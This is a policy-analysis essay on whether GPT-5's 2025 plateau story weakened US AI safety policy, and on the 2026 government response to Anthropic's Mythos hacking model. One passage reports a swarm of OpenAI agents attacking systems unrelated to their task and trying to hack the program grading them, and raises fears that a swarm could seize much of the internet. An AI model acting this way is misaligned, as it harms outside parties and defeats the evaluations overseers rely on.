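Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI policy adviser, went further. Lovely quotes him in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an introduction to interviews with 20 people who work on AI safety, as calling the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and "now effectively proven wrong". The word "now" suggests that something recent had convinced him. He may not have stayed convinced, because he later helped broker deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI for early access to AI, according to The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*.

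Not all of the administration's AI advisers thought AI progress had slowed. Dean Ball, who had just left the White House, wrote that frontier models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. He added that anyone who inferred a slowdown from GPT-5 was fooling themselves.

### Did the launch make Washington complacent?

About a week after GPT-5's launch, the weekly newsletter Transformer argued in *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* that preparing for powerful AI would come to seem less urgent. The article started from Altman's 2023 statement to Congress that releasing better models gradually gives institutions time to adjust. It argued that policymakers had come to take AGI seriously because of impressive models, so an unimpressive one could reverse that, and that they would "no doubt" pick up the slowdown story. This was a forecast, and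 the only policymaker the article named in support was Sacks.

In *GPT-5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote that Washington was already "rapidly deciding" that GPT-5 was a failure, that AI would not get much better and that AGI was no longer a worry. His direct evidence was a post by Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, saying that "tons of people who barely use AI" had asked him in the previous week what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed.

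Kasten's post is decent evidence that the story reached Washington, but it does not show that the story changed anybody's decision. Kasten did not think GPT-5 was a failure, but the people who asked him were unsure enough to consult a friend who works on AI policy. He did not say whether any of them had influence over a budget or a bill.

The Financial Times article seems to support the claim more strongly. Heikkilä and colleagues reported that suspicions of a slowdown were "already starting to feed into US trade and tech policy". They cited Sacks's post, a deal to sell Nvidia chips to China, unnamed analysts, and Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank. McBride thought the administration's enthusiasm for exporting American AI was "likely due to a different belief" about how probable a hard AGI take-off was. This is a plausible guess about motives, but it comes from an outsider.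 It also concerns a sudden take-off, which an official can dismiss while still expecting years of steady progress. Heikkilä and colleagues also acknowledged that Trump was always likely to give AI regulation a lower priority than Joe Biden had.

Mowshowitz concedes even more, pointing out that the administration was already pursuing market share for American chips, and had struck a deal with the United Arab Emirates, before GPT-5 existed. "Causation doesn't run backwards in time", he writes, and he calls the launch a talking point that "changes nothing" for officials who had already chosen their course. He still feared that a false belief in a stall could mislead the rest of the government later. These positions are compatible, but together they make a much smaller claim than the one about Washington rapidly deciding. On this account, committed officials used a convenient story, and it is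 unclear whether it persuaded anybody who was undecided.

Believing in a plateau did not always lead people to want less oversight, either. *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, an opinion piece published by Bloomberg Government for a Washington audience, presented the launch as proof of both a technical plateau and "a deep governance problem" at OpenAI, and as a warning to the whole industry.

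### The order of events

The dates below show that GPT-5 launched after many of the policies its critics might blame on it, so the launch could not have caused them.

| Date | Event | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes the safety bill SB 1047 | Weaker |
| 9–13 November 2024 | News organisations report diminishing returns at leading AI companies | Plateau story |
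| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order on AI safety | Weaker |
| 11 February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance speaks in Paris | Weaker |
| 3 June 2025 | The Commerce Department renames the US AI Safety Institute | Partly weaker |
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate rejects a ban on state AI laws | Protects state rules |
| Mid-July 2025 | Nvidia announces that it can resume sales of its H20 chip to China | Looser exports |
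| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI launches GPT-5 | Plateau story |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs the safety bill SB 53 | Stronger |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump says he will allow sales of the stronger H200 chip to China | Looser exports |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Weaker |
| Late December 2025 | New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act | Stronger |

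Timing cannot rule out the November 2024 reports as an influence on the new administration's policies, because the reports came before everything it did. The reasons officials gave and the promises they had already made are more useful evidence.

Biden's executive order of October 2023 set what AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* describes as a broad set of safety, security and civil rights requirements for AI. The Republican Party promised to repeal it in its platform of July 2024, four months before the first story about Orion. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the US Code, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Government Technology reported that week that, even before he took office, people had expected him to do so. On 23 January, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) set out the new policy, with the stated aims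 of American leadership and AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

Vance's speech to world leaders in Paris is probably the clearest statement of the new attitude. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. The Associated Press (2025) reported that the United States then did not sign a joint statement that more than 60 countries had signed.

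Vance wanted fewer rules for AI because he expected so much from it, not because he thought it had stalled. In his speech, he compared AI to the invention of the steam engine, as Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*. Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) quotes his warning that heavy regulation could kill a transformative industry "just as it's taking off". Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, also notes his remark that not all concerns about safety "go out the window".

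The renaming of the safety institute follows the same pattern. In June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The announcement twice describes AI systems as "rapidly developing". Under the announcement, CAISI keeps much of the institute's work, including voluntary testing agreements with companies and evaluations of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

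All of these federal decisions came before GPT-5, and officials did not cite slow progress as a reason for any of them. They may have acted on reasons they didn't state. But an administration that privately thought AI had plateaued would probably have said so, since that would have been an easy argument against safety rules.

### The fight over state laws

With few binding federal rules on frontier AI, states became the main source of new safety law, and the administration's allies in Congress tried to stop them. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Republican leaders tried again late in the year by attaching a similar measure to other must-pass legislation, but failed.

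According to *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), Trump then signed an order directing Sacks and another senior adviser to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz quickly published its own proposal with nine policy pillars, and Senator Marsha Blackburn released a large rival bill. By early 2026 the dispute was over what should replace state laws.

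This fight looked mostly the same before and after August 2025, which suggests that GPT-5 didn't make Washington complacent. The same party leaders pursued the same goal with the same main argument, and Congress refused them both times. Sacks was still warning at Davos in January 2026 that 1,200 different state AI laws could make America lose the race with China, as Bove (2026) reports in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*. The December order went further than anything Trump had done against state laws before, but two defeats in Congress explain that at least as well as disappointment with GPT-5 does.

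California did the opposite of what we would expect if the slowdown stories had made policymakers complacent. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 about six weeks before the first reports of a slowdown, when most people thought AI was advancing quickly. He signed SB 53 exactly a year after that veto, less than two months after GPT-5 came out. The legislature had passed the bill in mid-September, soon after headlines about AI hitting a wall. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

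One weakness of this comparison is that SB 53 requires much less of companies than SB 1047 would have. SB 1047 would have made developers take precautions against catastrophe and exposed them to lawsuits if they did not, while SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. The reason for the milder law is more likely that its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, learned from the veto and wrote a bill Newsom could sign than that legislators were less frightened in 2025. Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, long before GPT-5.

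New York is weaker evidence about whether belief in a plateau affected policy. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before GPT-5 came out, so legislators could not have been reacting to that model. Governor Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating a lighter version, closer to California's law and with much smaller fines. The plateau story might have helped the companies that wanted the bill weakened, but California's new law had also given her an obvious model to copy.

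Voters still wanted AI regulation, for reasons that have little to do with forecasts of AI progress. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which publicly opposes blocking state AI laws. They found that 62% of voters wanted states to be free to regulate AI and about 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children. A state legislator with those constituents had good reason to vote for AI laws even if no one ever built a better model than GPT-5.

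### Selling chips to China

Supporters of export controls want to keep the most powerful computing out of a rival's hands, so the controls are not safety rules in the ordinary sense. But the case for them depends more directly on forecasts of AI progress than the case for most safety rules does. If AGI is close, a few years' lead in computing might be worth almost any amount of lost sales. If AI will be an ordinary, useful product, a government might prefer to sell as many chips as possible and get other countries used to American technology. An official who came to believe in a plateau could logically go from supporting the controls to opposing them.

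The administration did reverse its policy on chip sales to China in 2025, but the launch of GPT-5 cannot explain the reversal. In April the administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, without a licence. In mid-July, more than three weeks before the launch, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Only their price, 15% of the revenue from the sales, emerged in August. Lovely nevertheless writes that Trump's decision to allow the sales followed "shortly" after Sacks's post, and Heikkilä and colleagues put the two in the same order. The most concrete example of GPT-5 changing federal policy therefore does not hold.

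Trump's later decisions are harder to dismiss as evidence. In August he said he might allow sales of a downgraded version of Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line of chips. In December he agreed to sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, in return for 25% of the revenue. Both steps went further than July's decision and came after his advisers had said publicly that AGI was not imminent.

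A change of belief about AI progress could have contributed to these policy decisions, but the administration's handling of Nvidia's H20 chip makes that explanation less convincing. Transformer reported that White House technology policy staff had not vetted the revenue-sharing proposal and that some officials were considering resigning over the issue. If the people who follow AI for the president had little part in the decision, their view of how fast AI was advancing probably did not drive it. Money and Nvidia's lobbying seem more likely causes.

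The administration approved chip sales to friendly countries on similar grounds. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced that it had authorized companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, in order to promote "continued American AI dominance".

### Competition, lobbying or a new government?

The change of government best explains the events of early 2025. It accounts for their timing, the promise to revoke Biden's order, and complaints about censorship and bias that make little sense as a response to a stall. British officials could read the same headlines, but in the week after GPT-5's launch Transformer reported that Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, had become the prime minister's AI adviser and would keep both jobs. The appointment was probably in preparation before the launch, so it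 is weak evidence of how Britain reacted to GPT-5, but it shows that one government could promote a safety official while another played safety down.

This explanation still leaves a role for belief, because a new government brings in people with different beliefs. Heikkilä and colleagues write that Silicon Valley executives had convinced many of Biden's staff that rapid growth in AI's abilities could be dangerous by the end of the decade. Mowshowitz complains that Sacks had been saying the same things since he joined the administration. Scepticism about AGI may therefore have influenced policy through the choice of advisers, without any slowdown story changing an adviser's mind.

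Officials mention competition with China most often, and it can fit either a fast or a slow forecast, depending on what they think the race is for. Vance's version assumed that AI would transform the economy. Krishnan told an interviewer in September 2025 that winning meant getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). That race for market share would continue, perhaps more fiercely, if every company's models stopped improving. Krishnan had already dismissed imminent AGI, so his forecast and his view of the race support each other. But the administration was pursuing market share months before GPT-5 was released.

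Industry lobbying also took place, but belief in a plateau isn't needed to explain it. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, urged Newsom to oppose SB 53 and four other AI bills. OpenAI suggested to him that California should treat the company as complying with state law because it had signed a European code of practice. A claim that AI has stalled would help lobbyists who want fewer rules, but it would be awkward for companies that were raising money on the promise of AGI.

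None of this rules out a small effect. A plateau story could have made a hesitant senator slightly less interested in a hearing, or a donor's call slightly more persuasive, and neither change would appear in a list of laws.

### Documents that would settle it

The most useful document would show one official changing position. For example, a Commerce Department adviser might have recommended against selling H200s in July 2025, then recommended it in October and cited GPT-5 or slower progress as the reason. Drafts of the December order could also help. If a draft from before GPT-5's launch on 7 August already contained the main provisions, the launch did not cause them. If staff deleted a section on catastrophic risk that autumn and noted in the margin that AGI was no longer a near-term concern, the complacency claim would be much stronger.

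Briefing papers would show whether the slowdown story reached policymakers. CAISI evaluates new models, so its assessments of GPT-5 could show whether officials heard that progress had slowed or that it was continuing as before. Lobbyists' handouts to congressional offices would show whether companies used the plateau as an argument. Public lobbying disclosure forms are much less useful because they list bills and topics but not what lobbyists said.

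Researchers can already search committee analyses and recorded debates on SB 53 and the RAISE Act for mentions of GPT-5, scaling or a slowdown, and compare them with the 2024 debates on SB 1047. The federal papers will take longer to obtain, because agencies can withhold drafts and internal advice, and the public generally cannot request a president's records until five years after he leaves office. For Trump's second term that means 2034 at the earliest, and he can keep confidential advice closed for longer.

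## What happened to safety policy when the slowdown story collapsed in 2026?

In 2026, within weeks of learning how well one frontier model could hack, the US government began taking unprecedented control over such models. This looks like the opposite of the complacency some people claimed to see in 2025. But officials seem to have responded mainly to the hacking danger, and much less to the general news that AI was advancing fast. When the head of a leading AI company gave faster progress as a reason to slow down, President Trump replied that America had to stay ahead.

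### One model's hacking skills

In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into software. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems first. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that Mythos was a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

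On that estimate, a model with the same skill would have arrived around November even if progress had stayed at its earlier pace. An official who trusted the trend could have prepared in 2025, but the White House acted after the model existed.

Anthropic wanted to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120, but the White House objected, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Officials worried about security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve government customers as well. Anthropic denied that computing power was a problem. The White House had no specific authority to block the expansion and had not said what would lead it to try, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Anthropic could in theory have refused. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who had dismissed talk of a slowdown after GPT-5,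 called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

By early May the administration was discussing a formal government review of new models before their release. In the same week Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give CAISI, the Commerce Department's renamed AI safety institute, early access to their models. The law firm DWT (2026) notes that this kind of testing began under Biden. So about fifteen months after Vance's speech in Paris, the administration was expanding a programme it had inherited.

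### What the government adopted

Trump planned to sign an AI executive order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*). An earlier outline would have given the government 90 days with each covered model (Washington Technology, 2026, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*). The version he signed on 2 June gives it up to 30 days.

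Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has agencies run a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create mandatory licences. Much of the rest concerns defending government networks, repairing software flaws and prosecuting hackers. The order does not mention biological weapons or the loss of human control over AI.

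Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using it or the newer Mythos 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw both. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that officials feared users could get round the models' cyber safeguards, and that they relied on export law because the United States had no AI-specific safety law. Officials lifted the restrictions after a couple of weeks, when Anthropic agreed to add guardrails, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*.

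The administration turned to OpenAI next. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that officials wanted GPT-5.6 to go only to a small set of approved partners at first. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied, then released the model broadly in July. A White House official denied having approved anything, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

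The voluntary framework that Trump had ordered was ready in early August, but the White House did not publish it, and it was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions*. Sources told Axios that it covers only closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files to themselves (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). The models must also have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but the framework defines neither clearly. Leaving out open models is a large gap, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

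*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner's article for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes the framework as voluntary in name only. That seems fair for the summer of 2026. The government had just forced a competitor's models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an order. Conner also considers the two main sets of duties in Biden's order minor compared with what Trump's officials had built. But Trump's version depends on threats and goodwill, and a later official could drop it without repealing anything.

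### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors.

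The other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

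He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

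Amodei thought proposals to pause in 2023 had made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year were too weak to deceive anyone or launch attacks, so studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought rapid progress therefore made a slowdown both more urgent and more useful.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported him, which was surprising given how fiercely their companies compete. Anthropic and OpenAI also acted on the first step. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had such access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced similar agreements with four organisations in November.

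Trump rejected the idea within a day. He told reporters in Ireland that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He later called the warnings a hoax and a conspiracy that helped China. Chinese state media called the proposal an American strategy to contain China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Each side assumed a slowdown would favour the other. They can't both be right, but their accusations show how hard Amodei's third step would be.

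Others thought Amodei was serving his own business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. He questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Sacks suspected an attempt to burden newer rivals with rules, and pointed out that Anthropic could face huge liability claims if its products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He wrote that if the companies were frightened, they could slow down without anyone's permission.

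The charge of self-interest is somewhat plausible, since the leading company gains most if everyone slows down. It explains Anthropic's position better than OpenAI's, because OpenAI is trying to catch up and should want the opposite. All the large companies might still gain from rules that small ones could not afford to follow. But a company's motive for warning of a danger is weak evidence about whether the danger is real. Jensen Huang, who dismissed the warnings, also has a financial interest, because he runs Nvidia and a slowdown would leave its chips unsold.

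### The same belief as a reason to race

Trump believed that AI was powerful. On 29 September he promised never to "stifle the growth of a technology that will be bigger than the industrial revolution" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI*). Some of his officials took the danger seriously. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Wall Street Journal in the spring that someone might use AI to create something ten times worse than Covid. He also said that "if we don't win in AI, then it's game over".

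There is nothing inconsistent about this. Suppose that slowing down lowers the chance of an AI disaster by $r$ but raises the chance that a rival country wins the race by $q$. If $D$ is the harm from a disaster and $V$ is the harm from losing the race, slowing down is worth it when

$$rD > qV$$

Someone who comes to believe that AI will be twice as powerful may well double both $D$ and $V$. The doubling cancels out, so they feel more strongly about AI but make the same choice.

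A made-up example shows why an official might accept a review but reject a slowdown. Suppose a slowdown lowers the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points and raises the rival's chance of winning by 10 points. The slowdown is worthwhile only if a disaster would be more than five times as bad as losing. Now suppose a 30-day check before release lowers the chance of disaster by 1 point and raises the rival's chance of winning by half a point. The check is worthwhile if a disaster would be more than half as bad as losing. Amodei's second and third steps are meant to reduce $q$, because slowing down helps competitors less if they slow down too.

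The agreement that Trump and the companies signed on 29 September fits this reasoning. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI promised internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. None of these commitments limits the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of later laws.

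On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for the accord's four main goals, including hiring external auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The accord remains nonbinding.

### Did fast progress or one danger move officials?

Most of the evidence suggests that officials were reacting to one danger rather than to rapid progress in general. The testing in the June order covers only cyber capabilities, which Mythos had demonstrated. Officials with a broader fear would probably have included biological weapons and loss of control, as Anthropic's proposal for mandatory testing did that month.

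Officials also kept opposing other AI rules. In the same weeks that the White House was trying to limit access to Mythos, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, and the administration was pressing Republican states to weaken or drop AI bills. This makes more sense if officials wanted federal control over a capability that could be used against American networks, and still saw most regulation as a handicap, than if they had been converted to AI safety.

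Amodei gave a similar account in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that people who could see where AI was heading had struggled for years to persuade policymakers, to whom AI's abilities at the time looked fairly ordinary, and that Mythos Preview changed this. Amodei is not neutral about his own company's product, but he was admitting that his forecasts had failed to persuade, and people seldom invent that kind of admission.

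The contrast between April and September supports the same conclusion. A working model with dangerous skills led to restrictions within weeks. Amodei's essay, which relied on accelerating progress and a forecast of damage, led the president to talk about a hoax. But the comparison isn't a clean test, because Amodei also asked for much more. A government might agree to inspect one model but refuse to slow a whole industry, even if it found both warnings equally convincing.

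Mythos was also evidence of fast progress, so nobody can fully separate the two explanations. An official who had believed in a plateau might have dismissed the first reports about the model as marketing. Belief in fast progress may therefore have helped officials take the warning seriously, even if that belief alone was too weak to change policy.

### The November statements

Outside the United States, leaders responded more to the general pace of AI. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China,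 Google and Meta did not sign.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction, according to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on oversight, disclosure and independent checks.

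Burnham's warning is one of the clearest cases of a leader asking for more safety because he expects rapid progress, but it is mostly a request to other governments. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wanted international principles before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. So far, belief in fast progress has led to many statements abroad but few binding duties.

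### How the shift compares with 2025

The American response to Mythos was larger, faster and easier to trace than anything that followed GPT-5's disappointing launch.

| | After GPT-5, August 2025 | After Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What officials could observe | A bad launch and similar scores across companies | A model that could exploit software flaws |
| First federal action linked to it | None that holds up | A request to limit access, within weeks |
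| New presidential order linked to it | None that holds up | Order on frontier models, in about two months |
| Strongest measure | None that holds up | Export controls that took two models off the market |
| New federal law on frontier safety | None | None |

This comparison exaggerates the difference between the two years, because complacency is harder to document than orders and requests. Federal policy was also already permissive by August 2025, so there was little left to weaken in response to talk of a plateau, but plenty of room to tighten in April 2026.

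State legislation doesn't show a sudden reversal either. California and New York enacted frontier safety laws in late 2025, and Amodei lists a similar Illinois bill from early 2026, before Mythos.

Other changes around the same time could explain part of the federal shift. Sacks had recently left as Trump's AI adviser, which removed a strong opponent of regulation from the White House, though he apparently still had enough influence to help delay the order in May. The government also wanted Mythos for its own use, and the NSA was using it to search for flaws in Microsoft's products. Limiting other customers' access could therefore protect the government's supply as well as the public.

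Anthropic's quarrel with the administration is a more serious complication. The Defense Department had been in a dispute with the company since February over the military's use of its models and had tried to label it a supply-chain risk, so the export controls in June may have been partly a punishment. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) describes how people wondered whether the government was singling Anthropic out, until the news about GPT-5.6 suggested a broader policy. But the government treated OpenAI more mildly, so the quarrel may still have affected how harshly officials acted.

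Anger about data centres was also growing among voters in both parties, and the midterm elections were approaching. This probably helps to explain the September accord, which Trump signed at a meeting meant to address Americans' fears about AI and then posted online himself. It explains the August framework much less well, because a government trying to reassure worried voters would be unlikely to keep its new safety rules secret.

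## Do people who expect slower progress care less about safety?

People who expect slower AI progress seem to worry a little less about catastrophe, but the link is weak, and many of them still want safety research and regulation. It is much less clear that hearing about a plateau makes people care less. Experiments that made risks feel closer had mixed effects on the policies people support, but nobody seems to have tested what happens when people read that AI has stalled. Repeated surveys also give little support to the idea that expecting slower progress makes people complacent. AI researchers became much more supportive of safety work between 2016 and 2022, while some of their forecasts moved decades later.

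### Forecasts of 2026, 2030 and 2060

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment that Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. They randomly assigned each person to a control group or to one of three forecasts, in which "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about job loss, and they did not raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three forecast groups, they found that reading any forecast raised concern about unemployment but did not change people's policy preferences.

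This casts some doubt on the common assumption that people support AI regulation more when they expect human-level AI soon. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, for example, tells policymakers to expect more support for AI legislation if people think human-level AI is less than five years away.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* found that, of the three forecasts, only the one for 2060 significantly raised worry about losing jobs. If more distant forecasts made people complacent, the 2060 group should have been the calmest. The paper suggests that people may have found 2060 more credible than claims of imminent disruption. That is plausible, since someone told that AI will take their job within two years can refuse to believe it. But one significant result out of three could also be luck, and it does not establish that the 2060 group was more worried than the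 2026 group.

The experiment could also have missed a small effect. With $n$ people in each of two groups, the smallest difference that researchers have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

$$d = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where $d$ is in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Four equal groups would have had about 610 people each, which gives $d \approx 0.16$. On a five-point scale that is usually about a fifth of a point. So the experiment is good evidence that moving the date by 34 years does not transform people's views on automation policy, and weak evidence that it does nothing at all.

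Menon and Zhang's study is weaker evidence about plateau stories. It asked about job loss, and a person's views on retraining schemes may have little to do with their views on testing whether models can help make bioweapons. More importantly, all three forecasts predicted that transformative AI would arrive. A headline about AI hitting a wall suggests that transformative AI may not arrive at all, or may not come from anything companies are building now. Someone who would worry about their children's careers after reading a forecast of 2060 could stop thinking about AI after reading that headline.

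### Making a risk feel close

A risk can feel distant because it is far in the future, but also because people think it is unlikely or will happen to somebody else. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tried to make two risks feel personal. Participants spent about six minutes writing a story about how an event would disrupt their own lives, while an AI suggested continuations. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training. In the other, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack that had disrupted satellites.

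In both experiments, the writers felt much closer to the risk than people who used the same tool to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The difference was 0.80 standard deviations in the medical experiment and 0.90 in the satellite one. The effect on their policy views was much less consistent. Support for satellite security rose by 0.67 standard deviations, but support for science funding rose by only 0.10, which Ashkinaze and colleagues could not distinguish from zero.

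The researchers had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less polarising. They also changed the questions between the two experiments, replacing two that had drawn almost no change in answers with seven sliders designed to leave more room for support to rise. Some of the difference between 0.10 and 0.67 may therefore come from better measurement. It is hard to say which of the two subjects AI safety resembles more.

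In the science experiment, support rose by 0.21 standard deviations among people who said they knew little about science funding, and hardly changed among the rest. If opinions about AI work the same way, headlines about a stall would most affect people who had never thought much about AI risk, and least affect specialists. That would be somewhat reassuring for safety researchers, but most legislators are not specialists, so the headlines could still affect them.

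Policy support can also change without any change in perceived risk. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 working-age adults in Britain use generative AI. Using it did not make them feel more at risk, and it improved their opinion of the technology, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy. Belief may lead to worry and then to policy support in some people, but opinions about policy evidently change in other ways too.

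Newer experiments have mostly focused on economics or on arguments about danger. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about automation and its economic effects, to find out why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, which tested whether hearing about the risks changed people's minds. Neither study varied how fast AI seemed to be improving.

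### "Too far away to be worth worrying about"

Experts have usually heard the arguments already, so their answers show more clearly whether someone can expect slow progress and still care about safety. Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* About two-thirds were academic researchers, and only around ten worked on AI safety. Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists.

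Of these experts, 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". But 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, the two groups must overlap by at least

$$42\% + 77\% - 100\% = 19\%$$

of the sample. In other words, at least 45% of those who thought AGI too distant to worry about still wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophe.

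This isn't necessarily a contradiction. A researcher might expect a catastrophe from something well short of AGI, such as a model that helps terrorists. They might also think that worrying about remote dangers is part of a researcher's job but not everyone else's. It is also easy to agree that researchers "should be concerned", since Field did not ask anyone to give up anything, such as a grant, for it.

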